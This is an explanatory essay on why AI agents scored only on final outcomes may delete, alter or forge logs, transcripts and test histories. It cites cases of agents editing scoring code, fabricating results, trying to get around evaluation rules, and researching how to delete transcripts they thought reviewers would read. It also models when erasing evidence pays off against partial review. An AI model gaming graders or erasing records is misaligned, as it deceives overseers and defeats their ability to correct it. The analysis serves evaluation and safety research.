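# Why AI agents judged on outcomes may destroy the records of how they worked

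## What does it mean to judge an agent by its outcome?

An outcome-judged agent is an AI system whose reward or score depends on the result of its work, not on the steps that led to it. Most current tests score agents this way. A coding agent passes if the program works when the agent stops, and a booking agent passes if the reservation exists. The work leaves traces, such as logs, test results and saved versions of files, which people rely on to learn how the agent reached its result. Erasure means deleting or altering those traces so that they no longer show what happened. An agent that used a forbidden method may do better if the traces are gone. This concerns AI safety researchers because agents now do a great deal of work that nobody watches step by step.

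### Agents, histories and transcripts

The basic terms come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trying actions and receiving rewards. Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, give the usual definitions. An *agent* makes a series of decisions, and its *environment* is whatever it interacts with. At each decision time t the agent observes the environment's *state* Sₜ, meaning the variables that describe how things currently stand, and selects an *action* Aₜ. It receives a *reward* Rₜ, a number that expresses what the designers want more of, and the environment moves to its next state. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing: given the past and the current state, it assigns a probability to each available action. The *history* is the full sequence so far:

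Hₜ = (S₁, A₁, R₁, …, Sₜ, Aₜ, Rₜ)

In this general form, the reward at any step may depend on everything that came before it, so designers can reward how an agent reached a result as well as the result itself. Many methods make a narrower assumption, the Markov property, under which the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. Gazi and colleagues point out that one can always satisfy this assumption by defining the state as the entire history, although such a state may be too large to use. In a system built that way, judging the final state would amount to judging the whole run, because the final state would contain the run. Actual computers keep only part of their history, in log files, saved versions and test reports. These are part of the current state, and an agent with the right permissions can change them like any other file. A *process record* is any part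 of the current state that preserves evidence of the history.

The agents discussed here use a large language model as their policy. A model on its own only produces text. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), describes an agent as a model plus a *harness*, the ordinary code that runs the model in a loop. The harness gives the model the task and a list of tools. The model writes a message, which may contain a request to run a command, edit a file or query a database (a *tool call*). The harness carries out the call and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. The loop stops when the model submits its work or the run hits a limit on steps, time or cost. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that some runs take a handful of calls and others take thousands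 of steps.

The *transcript* is the record of this loop. It consists of the agent's messages, its tool calls and their results, and any reasoning the model writes out. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by the AI company Anthropic, distinguishes the transcript from the *outcome*, which is the state of the environment at the end. For example, an agent may end its transcript by saying it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the database contains a reservation.

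### How a final-state check works

A final-state check tests the environment after the agent has finished. *STAGE-Claw* (Liang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 40 personal-assistant tasks involving calendars, email and files, defines this formally. A run begins in a state s₀ and ends, after n steps, in a state sₙ. The designers choose a set G of acceptable final states in advance and hide it from the agent. The run succeeds if sₙ is in G, so two runs that end in the same state get the same result, whatever happened in between. The agent must also preserve "relevant existing state", but whoever writes the check decides whether that includes a log file. If they leave it out, a run can pass whether it keeps or deletes the log.

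The most familiar check of this kind is a test suite. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, gives an agent a real bug report from an open-source project and lets it edit the code. The benchmark then runs the project's tests and accepts the solution if the failing tests now pass and none of the others break.

*ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to 2,910 small tasks on web pages. In one task, the page shows three similar tables, labelled Orders, Invoices and Payouts, and the agent has to filter Invoices to late payments in euros and then click Apply. A short program, the verifier, checks the page's internal state. Invoices must have both filters, the other two tables must have none, and the choice must have been put into effect with the Apply button. The paper calls this the "committed end state". An agent that filtered the wrong table and then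 undid its mistake would still pass if it stayed within the 20-step limit.

*StateAct* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness for agents that operate a desktop computer, which deliberately hides the main agent's history from the verifier. When the main agent declares a task finished, a second agent checks the result with only the task instruction and the means to inspect the machine. It never sees the first agent's messages, plan or reasons for stopping, so a persuasive account of the work cannot sway it. In one run it found that only 8 of 14 events had reached the calendar, although a copy elsewhere on the machine was complete. It did much worse with results that had the right form but the wrong content, and it accepted 68 of the 76 imperfect results that reached it. It would also never see evidence of a shortcut (a forbidden or unintended way of passing) if that evidence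 was in the transcript.

### Why designers judge outcomes

The most obvious reason to judge agents by outcome is cost. Anthropic describes graders written in ordinary code as fast, cheap, objective and reproducible, and human graders as slow and expensive. Kirgis and colleagues argue against relying on outcomes alone, but they grant that the practice is simple and scalable and "appears objective".

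The better reason to judge agents by outcome is probably that it is fair to unexpected solutions. Engineers who write tests for agents tend to check for particular tool calls in a particular order. Anthropic found such tests too brittle, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the designers did not foresee. It advises grading what the agent produced rather than the path it took. Keren, Calderon and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *A Matter of TASTE* about τ-Bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks. The benchmark's designers write one reference sequence of tool calls and store the state it produces. Any other sequence that reaches that state counts as equally correct.

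Success in training strengthened the habit of judging agents by outcome. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 were early models trained at scale on rewards from automatic checks. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) credits this line of work with showing that a simple check of the outcome can draw out reasoning without a second model trained to assign rewards. The approach is weaker on long tasks, because a single reward at the end gives every step the same credit, whether the step was useful, redundant or wrong. This is one reason to use process supervision, which rewards or checks the steps themselves.

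Designers know how much information an outcome check discards. *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve* (2026) uses an evaluator that compares the final database with a reference copy, and states that "Task success is a single bit". Kirgis and colleagues give the example of two coding agents that both score zero, one because of a small syntax error and the other because it deleted an entire branch of the project.

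### What a pass leaves open

An agent can pass the check without doing the task. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, published at the end of 2025 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Hamin and Edelman define evaluation cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how its designers implemented it, in a way that spoils the measurement. It takes two forms. In solution contamination, the model finds information that improperly reveals the answer. In grader gaming, it satisfies the automatic scoring without doing the intended work. *Examples of cheating in CAISI's agent evaluations*, from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates AI models, describes a situation that allows grader gaming. The evaluator wants the agent to fix a fault in the code, but the grader checks only whether the unit tests pass.

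CAISI built a tool that uses language models to search the transcripts of its past evaluations, and people confirmed each successful case of cheating. On SWE-bench Verified, at least 0.1% of the logs held a solution that came from contamination, and at least 0.2% held one that came from gaming the grader. The figure was 0.3% on Cybench, a set of security puzzles, and 4.8% on an internal benchmark about known software vulnerabilities. These are lower bounds, since the tool can miss cases. Unsuccessful attempts were much more common. Models working on SWE-bench Verified sometimes tried to change the tests, but failed because the scoring system restores the tests before grading. The rates also come from older models. In newer tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, all five frontier models tried to get around the rules of cybersecurity evaluations, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier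 AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

NIST counts a solution as cheating if it goes against what the evaluator intended, whether or not the model understood that the solution was illegitimate. A case in NIST's count therefore shows that a score was wrong, but not whether the model meant to deceive.

CAISI's successful cases had all satisfied their graders, and the investigators found them because someone had kept the transcripts. A pass reveals a shortcut by itself only on unusual tasks, such as those in *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026). The agent had to set up software that needs a component it could not legitimately obtain, so any run whose tests passed must have faked something. With one harness, agents faked something in all 16 runs without a rule against it and in 15 of 24 runs with one. The two existing harnesses in the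 study mostly recorded such runs as successes. The samples are small, but the reasoning does not depend on their size. Ordinary tasks also have honest solutions, so someone has to look at the records to tell whether a pass came from one or from a shortcut.

### Who writes, changes and reads the records

*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) uses "log" for any record that the use of an AI system generates, from prompts and tool results to timestamps and error codes. To study erasure, it helps to sort these records by who writes them, who can change them and who reads them.

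| Process record | Who writes it | Who can change it | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | The harness, from the model's messages and the tools' results | Whoever controls the harness's storage; the agent too, if its tools reach that storage | Evaluators, automated scanners, sometimes the public |
| Test history (results of earlier test runs) | The testing program | The agent, if the results sit among its working files; otherwise the operators of the test server | Developers and reviewers |
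| Version history (saved stages of the code) | Version-control software, at the command of the agent or a developer | Anyone with sufficient rights over the repository, often including the agent | Developers, and agents that work on the code later |
| System and application logs | The operating system and the applications | Administrators, and any agent that runs with their rights | Operators and security staff |
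| Audit trail (a record kept for accountability) | Ideally a service outside the agent's control | The administrators of that service | Auditors and investigators |
| The agent's notes and final report | The agent | The agent | Users, reviewers, the agent itself at later steps |

The third column depends more on permissions than on the type of record. Liang and colleagues give their agents ordinary user access to the file system and terminal, which is enough to alter many files on a normal computer. A transcript is usually safer because the harness can store it outside the agent's environment.

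People who run evaluations also remove records, and some removals are good practice. Anthropic noticed its model Claude gaining an unfair advantage on some internal tests by reading version histories left over from earlier trials. NIST's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* lists removing such histories from the test environment as a remedy when they leak the solution. Dubois and colleagues mention filtering out incomplete runs and personal information before analysis. A gap in the records can thus have several innocent explanations, which complicates any rule that counts gaps against the agent.

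Reviewing an agent's records can also be difficult. The documentation of *Transect* (2026), a tool for analysing long runs, warns that what reviewers can inspect depends on what the source records contain. Kirgis and colleagues add that an agent's instructions may come partly from the benchmark, the harness and the model's provider, so even reconstructing what the agent saw takes work. They consider the model's written reasoning especially valuable because it often shows intent before any action does. Automated scanners can read a log during or after the run, but scanning it afterwards is possible only if the log survives.

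### Reward, score and review

In training, the result of the check becomes the reward. *Learning to Act under Noise* (2026) describes a widely used arrangement in which a verifier judges the final state, or sometimes the full sequence of steps, and returns a single number. The training procedure then adjusts the policy to make high numbers more likely. In *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026), the language model is the policy and receives its reward once, at the end. This kind of training can strengthen a shortcut even if the model has no idea of rules or detection. It could also strengthen record erasure if erasing records raises the reward.

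An evaluation score does not change the model. Kirgis and colleagues observe that people use such scores to make decisions about release, funding and deployment. An agent under evaluation has a reason to pursue a high score only if its training or instructions have already given it one. NIST has separate terms for training and evaluation. "Reward hacking" refers to unintended solutions that a model converges on in training, and "cheating" refers to unintended solutions that invalidate a measurement. The two are connected because a model may learn a strategy in training and use it later under evaluation.

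Human reviewers can later overturn a score in either direction. NIST advises evaluators to discard runs where they find cheating or, if rule-breaking is common, to have a language-model judge mark those runs as failures. Anthropic's staff read transcripts of failed runs to see whether the agent made a real mistake or the grader rejected a valid answer. The company's model Opus 4.5 once failed a flight-booking test, as written, because it had found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result. Outsiders can also review runs using the logs that the SWE-bench project publishes for its leaderboard entries. After users discovered a loophole in the benchmark, community members went back through those logs to work out how much it had affected the results.

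## When does an agent gain by destroying its records?

Deleting a log usually doesn't change an agent's score, because a final-state check that ignores the log gives the same result either way. Deletion also usually takes a little effort, since every command uses up a step and may go wrong. An agent that pursued only this score would therefore leave its records alone, even the record of a shortcut.

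Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, used a check of this kind to test 13 models on long tasks with data and code. The grader reads a single output folder and recomputes the correct answers where the agent has no access. A separate program checks the log of commands and file accesses and labels any shortcuts. A run can be both correct and exploitative, and Thaman reports the two results side by side. Deleting the log would not raise the correctness score.

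An agent gains by destroying its records only if the check covers them, someone who can lower the score reads them later, or keeping them uses resources.

### When the check covers the record

Suppose a company requires that its error log show no errors after an update. A program that searches the log for errors will find none if the update went well, but also if the log is empty or missing. An agent whose update caused a fault can therefore pass by repairing the fault or by deleting the record of it, and deletion is probably easier. The agent gains from deletion even if nobody reviews its work and it has no earlier shortcut to hide. The company could require that the log exist and contain an entry for each step of the update, but an agent with the right permissions could still remove only the lines that report errors.

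An agent can exploit the same weakness by making up records. In one of Thaman's tasks, the agent had to train a model and report its accuracy. The submission checker tested only whether the report contained the required numbers and whether a model file existed. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained mainly by reinforcement learning, once filled in plausible numbers it had never measured, and the submission passed. Thaman caught it by recomputing the results on hidden data.

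Sometimes the score is itself a record that the agent can write. In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) gave agents machine-learning tasks and let them edit the code that measured their performance. Without being told to cheat, the agents tried to change this code in about half of the runs. When the researchers computed the score with a clean copy of the code kept elsewhere, no tampering succeeded.

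### When someone reads the record later

The accounting firm Arthur Andersen was lax about following its written policy on destroying records until it had reason to expect that outsiders would read them. *Detection Avoidance* (Sanchirico, 2006), a law review article on how offenders hide evidence, recounts that in 2000 Andersen dismissed some of its shredding staff to save money. By June 2001, the accountants who worked on Enron, an energy company later exposed for fraud, sat among piles of paper that they were supposed to destroy under that policy. After Andersen learned that the US Securities and Exchange Commission was making inquiries, shredding surged and the deletion of electronic documents rose to at least three times its usual level, according to the government's court brief. (The Supreme Court later overturned the firm's conviction because of faulty jury instructions.)

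AI agents increasingly have their logs read. Kirgis and colleagues read public agent logs to catalogue the ways an evaluation can mislead, then compared the catalogue with the findings of several safety organisations. Such reading gives an agent a reason to destroy a log only if the readers act on what they find by lowering a score the agent pursues. An evaluator who fails every cheating run lowers the correctness score, but the program that reads Thaman's logs leaves it unchanged.

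### When keeping the record costs something

Leftover files take up space and clutter a project. Anthropic notes in its prompting advice that its Claude 4 models may create temporary files while testing and revising code, and it offers a sample instruction to remove them at the end. If a grader marks down untidy results, an agent gains by deleting such files, even if it has nothing to hide. Some of them may be test scripts and test results that show how the agent worked.

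Records are also useful to whoever keeps them, which is a reason not to destroy them. Sanchirico points out that people write things down because memory is poor and colleagues need to coordinate, so those who avoid creating evidence work less well. An agent's notes serve a similar purpose on a long task. If it deletes them halfway, it may repeat work or lose track of what remains. It no longer needs them at the very end of a run, so it should lose the least by deleting them then.

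### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, an agent can attempt a task honestly and pass with probability 0.60, or take a shortcut and pass with probability 0.95. A pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0. Reviewers examine 30% of the passing runs and change the score to 0 if they find a shortcut in the record. Erasing the record lowers the agent's score by 0.01 and always hides the shortcut, and reviewers do not change the score if they find no record.

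Without review, the shortcut is worth 0.95 on average. Erasing the record lowers this to 0.94, because erasing carries a penalty of 0.01 and brings no benefit. With review, the shortcut is worth 0.95 × 0.70 = 0.665 if its record survives, since it has to pass the check and then escape review. If the agent erases the record, the shortcut is still worth 0.94.

| What the agent does | No review | 30% of passes reviewed | All passes reviewed |
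|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Shortcut, record kept | 0.95 | 0.665 | 0 |
| Shortcut, record erased | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

The general condition follows from comparing the two shortcut rows. Let *p* be the probability that the shortcut passes, *r* the probability that someone reviews a passing run, *q* the probability that erasure works, and *c* its cost. A shortcut with its record intact is worth *p*(1 − *r*). With erasure, the reviewers catch it only if they look and the erasure has failed, so it is worth *p*(1 − *r*(1 − *q*)) − *c*. The second value is larger when

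*p* × *r* × *q* > *c*

In the example, the left side is 0.95 × 0.30 × 1 = 0.285, far more than the right side, 0.01. The condition assumes that reviewers always recognise a shortcut when the record is intact. If they recognise only half, the left side falls to 0.1425, and the agent still gains a lot by destroying the record.

### Why occasional review can make things worse

With these values, an agent gains by erasing its records once slightly more than 1% of passing runs are reviewed. Above that rate, more review does not further reduce what the shortcut is worth to an agent that can erase. Raising the review rate from zero to 30% lowers such an agent's payoff by 0.01, but the developers lose the evidence. If nobody had read the records, the agent would have had no reason to erase them, and they would have remained available to anyone who later decided to look.

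So occasional review of a record that the agent can alter creates an incentive to alter it. This is a problem because a sensible developer with a limited budget would start with occasional review. Review is still worth doing, because it works against agents that cannot erase the record, or that have neither thought of erasing it nor learned to. Even then, it needs to be fairly frequent. In the example, when the record is intact, the honest attempt is the better choice only if reviewers examine more than about 37% of passes. If the agent cannot alter the log, *q* is zero and the gain from hiding the shortcut disappears.

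Partial protection of the records helps most when review is frequent. If reviewers examine every pass, the agent does better by cheating and erasing the records than by working honestly only if erasure succeeds at least 64% of the time. If they examine 30% of passes, the agent does better by cheating even if erasure never succeeds.

Harsher penalties have a similar problem. Sanchirico calls it the "detection avoidance principle": punishing an offence discourages people from committing it, but gives those who still commit it more reason to hide it. Suppose that a discovered shortcut scores −1 instead of 0. If the record survives, the shortcut is now worth only 0.38, so the agent does better by being honest. If the agent can erase the record, the shortcut is still worth 0.94, and the gain from erasing, before subtracting the effort it takes, has doubled from 0.285 to 0.57. Sanchirico adds that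 the effort of hiding an offence also deters it a little. That effort may be substantial for a company that runs a shredding programme, but a software agent may need only one command, and in the example this effort is the only deterrent.

Honest agents can also have a reason to erase their records. Sanchirico notes that penalties may lead innocent people to manage their evidence too, because they fear being wrongly charged. In the example, an honest agent gains by erasing its records if reviewers wrongly fail more than about 5.6% of the honest runs they examine. A missing record would then be only weak evidence that the agent took a shortcut.

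### Planning to erase

An agent can decide to erase its records because it works out that doing so will help. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) gives the example of a stock trader who wants to earn as much as possible. The trader might break the law and cover their tracks, and would then look as lawful as an honest trader but more effective. To plan this, an agent must be pursuing the score, expect someone to read the record, and know that it can change the record.

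For a planner, *r* is the review rate that the agent expects, regardless of the true rate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the evaluation organisation METR, describes an incident in which agents researched how to alter or delete their transcripts because they wrongly thought that the scorer would read them. An announced review can therefore cause erasure even if it never takes place, and a secret review can do so only if the agent guesses that it exists.

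A model's written reasoning sometimes shows that it planned a shortcut. Thaman found an explicit rationale in 72% of the runs with shortcuts among models that show their reasoning, and the models often presented the shortcut as efficient. In the other 28%, the models could have planned the shortcut without writing the plan down, or taken it out of habit. These figures are for shortcuts in general, not for erasing records.

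### Learning to erase

Training can reinforce erasure without any such plan. Most current training methods are forms of *policy gradient*, which adjusts the policy in the direction that raises the average reward. OpenAI's *Part 3*, a chapter of its introductory course on reinforcement learning, derives the formula. For a single reward *R* at the end of the run, it is

∇J(θ) = E[ Σₜ R · ∇ log π_θ(Aₜ | Xₜ) ]

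Here θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, J(θ) for the average reward they produce, and E for an average over many runs. Xₜ is all the input available to the agent at step t, and π_θ(Aₜ | Xₜ) is the probability that it chooses action Aₜ given that input. The expression ∇ log π_θ(Aₜ | Xₜ) is the direction in which to change θ to make that action more likely. The same *R* multiplies this term at every step, so a pass makes any deletions in the run more likely too.

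In practice, training methods subtract a *baseline*, typically the average reward, from each run's reward, so that a below-average run makes the actions in it less likely. (Impact penalties use an unrelated kind of baseline.) *TRIAGE* (2026) describes a popular method, GRPO, which has the model attempt the same task several times and gives each run the multiplier (*R* − mean) / standard deviation. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) explains that if some attempts pass and others fail, every tool call in a failed run receives a negative multiplier, even a call that did what it should.

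It may seem that deletions in passing runs must then become more common. On average they do not, provided that they have no effect on the reward. The reason is that the probabilities of all available actions add up to 1, so making one more likely makes the others less likely. If each action's push is weighted by how often the agent chooses that action, the pushes cancel:

Σₐ π_θ(a | Xₜ) · ∇ log π_θ(a | Xₜ) = Σₐ ∇π_θ(a | Xₜ) = ∇1 = 0

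If an agent can expect the same reward whether or not it deletes a log, training neither encourages nor discourages deletion on average, because the expected reward multiplies a sum that equals zero. OpenAI's *Extra Material* uses the same fact about the sum to prove that a reward received before an action gives the action no push on average. The argument also covers a later reward that the action cannot affect. Suppose a run passes 60% of the time whether or not the agent deletes the log, and the baseline is 0.60. Deletion then gets a push of +0.40 in 60% of cases and −0.60 in the other 40%, which averages to zero.

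Training reinforces deletion when it raises the agent's average reward. In the worked example with 30% review, deleting the record after a shortcut earns 0.275 more on average than keeping it, so training makes deletion in that situation more likely. For this to happen, the agent must sometimes delete a record during training, and the reviewers' verdicts must affect the reward. If people review runs only after training has ended, their findings don't affect what the agent learns, although an agent that expects the reviews may still plan around them.

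An agent that learns to delete its records after taking shortcuts may also delete them after honest runs. Deletion after an honest run lowers the reward by 0.01 and brings no benefit, so training discourages it only weakly. If the policy does not distinguish honest runs from shortcuts, deletion raises the average reward once shortcuts make up more than about 3.5% of runs. The agent would then routinely delete its records, mostly after honest work.

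### Reinforcement by chance

The cancellation is exact only on average, and training uses a limited number of runs. Suppose the model attempts a task eight times, five attempts pass, and one of the eight includes a pointless deletion. GRPO gives the deletion a multiplier of about +0.77 if that attempt passed and about −1.29 if it failed. These even out over many groups, but a single update may reinforce or discourage the deletion by chance.

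*AdaStep* (2026) documents this with GiGPO, a related method that gives credit to individual steps. On a task that required the agent to cool something, four runs in a group included a cleaning step that did nothing to meet the requirement. One run succeeded through later actions, and its cleaning step received a multiplier of 4.13. The cleaning step received −0.74 in each of the other three runs, so the four multipliers together favour a useless action.

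Early luck can have a lasting effect on an agent's behaviour. *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) describes "committal" behaviour, in which a baseline that is too low makes an agent likely to repeat whatever it has just tried, while one that is too high has the opposite effect. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained language models on random rewards in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. They proved that the multipliers average zero, as the theory predicts. The models' choices still became more predictable because of *clipping*, a limit on how much each update rewards a change in an action's probability. An agent that already tends to delete temporary logs might therefore start doing so more regularly, even if no reward favours it.

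Outcome-based training seems to leave many useless actions in place. When *TRIAGE* used a second model to pick out redundant and harmful steps, agents needed 10.4% fewer turns on simulated household tasks and 14.8% fewer on a shopping task than with GRPO alone. A useless deletion of records could survive training in the same way, because little in the training discourages it.

### Deletion without a motive

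Agents also destroy files by mistake, for example while tidying up. Fortune (2026) reported that the engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code to update a website when it erased the live site, including a database with years of course data. It was supposed to remove duplicates, but because of a setup error on a new laptop, the automation misidentified what was safe to delete. Grigorev recovered the data with help from the hosting company. In July, Willison (2026) quoted Thibault Sottiaux, who works on OpenAI's coding agent Codex, on reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. Sottiaux said this happened most often when the model, running with full access and no sandbox, tried to set up a temporary directory and made an "honest mistake" that deleted the user's home directory.

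Agents also destroy files by accident. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing file systems. YoloFS's *Study breakdown* covers the 207 reports that involved an incident or an exploit. Deletion was the agent's error in 39% of the cases where the researchers could tell, and 42% of the damage reached outside the project the agent was working on. Public reports overrepresent dramatic losses, so these figures don't measure how often agents delete things, but they do show that agents destroy many files that nobody would have used against them. The researchers also built a file system that lets agents see and undo the side effects of their commands. Agents using it reversed hidden destructive effects in 8 of 11 tasks, which they would have had little reason to do if they had wanted the destruction.

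The records of a run may not show whether deleting a log increased the agent's reward. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of how training assigns credit, proves that a run's text, actions and rewards can be consistent both with an action having helped and with its having done harm. The remedy is to restore the exact state before the action and continue from there many times, both with and without the action. To test erasure, developers would let the agent continue with the log deleted and with it intact, under the same check and the same review. The average difference in reward estimates the gain from erasure in that environment. Developers could not tell from this estimate why the agent deleted the log, but they could make it before training to find out whether they were about to reward the destruction of evidence.

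## What if it matters how an outcome was reached?

People often care how a result came about as well as what it is. A company may want software that passes its tests and also want its programmers not to have stolen the code. The best-known treatment of this idea in political philosophy is *Distributive Justice* (Nozick, 1974), part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, which contrasts two ways of judging whether a distribution of goods is just. Under an *end-state principle*, justice depends only on who ends up with what, while under a *historical principle*, it also depends on how people came to have it.

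Nozick's own theory is historical. People are entitled to what they acquired fairly when no one owned it, or received in a fair transfer from someone entitled to it. If a thief's victims had instead given the thief the same goods as presents, everyone would hold exactly what they hold after the theft. The thief is still not entitled to the goods, because the victims did not give them away. In the same way, an agent that faked its test results can't defend them by pointing out that an honest run could have produced the same files.

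Nozick used this theory to argue against redistributive taxation. Many philosophers reject that conclusion, but the distinction doesn't depend on it. Nozick points out that a socialist who thinks workers are entitled to what they produce also holds a historical view, and that hardly anyone would judge a convicted murderer's situation without asking why they are in prison. Schmidtz (2012), in *Nozick*, agrees that judging a distribution at a single moment is a serious mistake, but finds Nozick's categories harder to separate than they first look.

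An end-state principle does not become historical just because it covers more than one point in time. If a government gives people more now because they had less before, Nozick still counts this as an end-state principle, because it depends on what people had and not on what anyone did. Hourly copies of a project's files have the same limitation. They may show that a test changed overnight, but not who changed it or why.

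### Three things an agent could value

*Path-dependent value* is value that depends on how an outcome came about as well as on the outcome. To see how erasure affects it, let *h* be the true history of a run, *s* the final state, and *m*(*s*) the history that the records in the final state indicate. An agent could then value any of three things:

- the true history, U(*h*)
- the final state, U(*s*)
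- the recorded history, U(*m*(*s*))

Suppose an agent has to summarise a private file and should ask the owner before opening it. It writes an equally good summary whether or not it asks. An access log shows whether it asked, and anyone who relies on the log assumes that nothing went wrong if the log is empty.

| Run | Value of the true history | Value of the final state (the summary) | Value of the recorded history |
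|---|---|---|---|
| Asked, log kept | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Did not ask, log kept | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Did not ask, log erased | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If an agent opens a file without asking and then erases the log, the true history still includes opening the file, and now includes the erasure too. An agent that values the true history therefore gains from erasing the log only if doing so changes what happens later. For example, it might hide one lapse so that its operators keep it running, and then ask permission a thousand times. So an agent that cares about what really happened may still be dishonest, unless it also counts the cover-up as a serious wrong.

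An agent that values only the summary gains nothing from erasing the log. It would gain if the log were part of what it values, as with the company that wants an error log without errors. Valuing the recorded history is a special case of valuing the final state, because the records are part of that state. I treat it separately because it is easily confused with valuing the true history, which gives the same answer as long as the records are accurate.

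### Preferences that a Markov reward cannot express

Designers who care about the true history have to turn that preference into a reward. The standard choice is a *Markov reward*, which depends only on the current state and action, and sometimes on the next state. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) examines whether such rewards can express three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of *trajectories*, which are sequences of states and actions of a fixed length. A reward expresses a ranking of trajectories if their total rewards, possibly with later rewards discounted, put them in the right order. The paper proves that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward can express.

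The counterexample has two states and two actions. For example, suppose the agent first decides whether to ask for permission and then whether to open the file. It acts well if it asks and opens the file, or if it does neither. It acts badly if it opens the file without asking, or if it asks and then leaves the file closed, which wastes the owner's time. The state at the second step is the same whether or not the agent asked.

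Let A and N be the rewards for asking and not asking, O and C the rewards for opening the file and leaving it closed, and γ the discount on the second step. The good trajectories must earn more than the bad ones, so

A + γO > N + γO, which means A > N

N + γC > A + γC, which means N > A

They cannot both be true. If the designers add a bonus for asking, the agent will also ask when it has no use for the file, but without the bonus it has no reason to ask at all. Changing the discount doesn't help, because the discounted terms cancel.

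The theorem shows that such tasks exist, but not that Markov rewards fail to express every path-dependent preference. Abel and colleagues also give an efficient method that finds a suitable Markov reward for a given task or establishes that there is none. They tried it on random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, mostly with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward, so inexpressible tasks are evidently not confined to contrived examples. The share of sets without a suitable reward grew as the acceptable policies became less alike.

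Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks*, found further tasks of this kind. In one, the agent collects two sorts of reward, and its score is the lower of the two totals. What it should collect next depends on how much of each it already has, but a Markov reward cannot depend on those amounts. In another, the agent must always be *able* to return to its starting point, so success depends on what it could have done as well as what it did. Skalse and Abate grant that if the designers want one policy, and that policy always takes the same action in the same state, some Markov reward will make it the best one. They still think the ranking of the other policies matters, because training in a complex environment seldom finds the best policy.

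*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) gives the exact conditions for a Markov reward. It starts with preferences over histories and assumes the four usual axioms of rational choice: the preferences compare every pair of options, contain no cycles, do not change when both options are mixed with the same third one, and have no sudden jumps. These axioms make it possible to assign each history *h* a number *u*(*h*) and rank uncertain prospects by their average *u*. A Markov reward exists only if the preferences also meet a fifth condition, temporal γ-indifference. Without discounting, this means that if two histories are equally likely and the same step is added to the beginning of one of them, the agent must not care which one gets the extra step.

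The permission example violates this condition because it matters a great deal whether the request is followed by opening the file or by leaving it closed. Any rule of the form "do this only if you have done that" is likely to violate it too if the state does not show whether "that" has happened.

In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) treat reward as a language for expressing preferences and ask what a given language can express. They point out that many efficient methods for planning and learning rely on Markov rewards, a practical advantage unrelated to expressiveness. Designers therefore have good reason to keep the Markov reward and change the state instead.

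### Storing the history in the state

As Gazi and colleagues pointed out, a state that includes the whole history always satisfies the Markov property. Bowling and colleagues show how to construct the reward. When a step *t* follows a history *h*, the agent receives the change in value that the step brings:

*r*(*t*; *h*) = *u*(*h* followed by *t*) − *u*(*h*)

Over a whole run, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving the value of the complete history minus the value of the empty one. In the permission example, opening the file earns 1 if the agent has asked and 0 if it has not, while leaving the file closed earns 1 only if the agent has not asked. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) uses the same subtraction to divide a whole trajectory's reward among its steps, with each state encoding everything that has happened so far.

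Such a state keeps growing, but a much smaller memory is often enough. Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, derives the smallest memory that works. Two histories can share an entry in memory if they end in the same physical state, if the decision maker is indifferent between them under every plan for the future, and if they remain equivalent after any further step. The permission example needs only a single bit, which records whether permission was requested.

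A *reward machine*, a small automaton that tracks the agent's progress, puts this into practice. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) describes a simulated office in which an agent receives rewards of 1, 2 and 10 for completing three subtasks in the right order. The machine only has to store the current stage, but it needs a labelling function to identify which events have occurred.

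All of this assumes that the memory is accurate. In the mathematics, a fixed rule updates it at every step, and no action can change what it already holds. But on a real computer, if the agent can write to the place where the "asked" bit is stored, it can set the bit without asking anyone and then collect the reward for opening the file with permission. Forging the bit works at once, whereas the owner might have refused or taken a day to reply. The reward is still Markov and the agent is still maximising it, but it now depends on the recorded history, when the designers wanted it to depend on what actually happened. A reward machine has the same weakness if its labelling function reads events from a log that the agent can edit.

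The designers also can't avoid the problem by calculating the reward themselves. Bowling and colleagues allow for an outside observer who supplies the reward, but an observer who was not watching at the time has to rely on records too. Designers who want to reward the true history can only reward what some record shows, so the reward is no more trustworthy than the record.

### Agents that could erase their own memory

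An agent's own memory is also a record, and the agent may be able to access it. The theoretical work on this uses idealised agents with unlimited computing power to separate the effects of an agent's values from the effects of limited intelligence.

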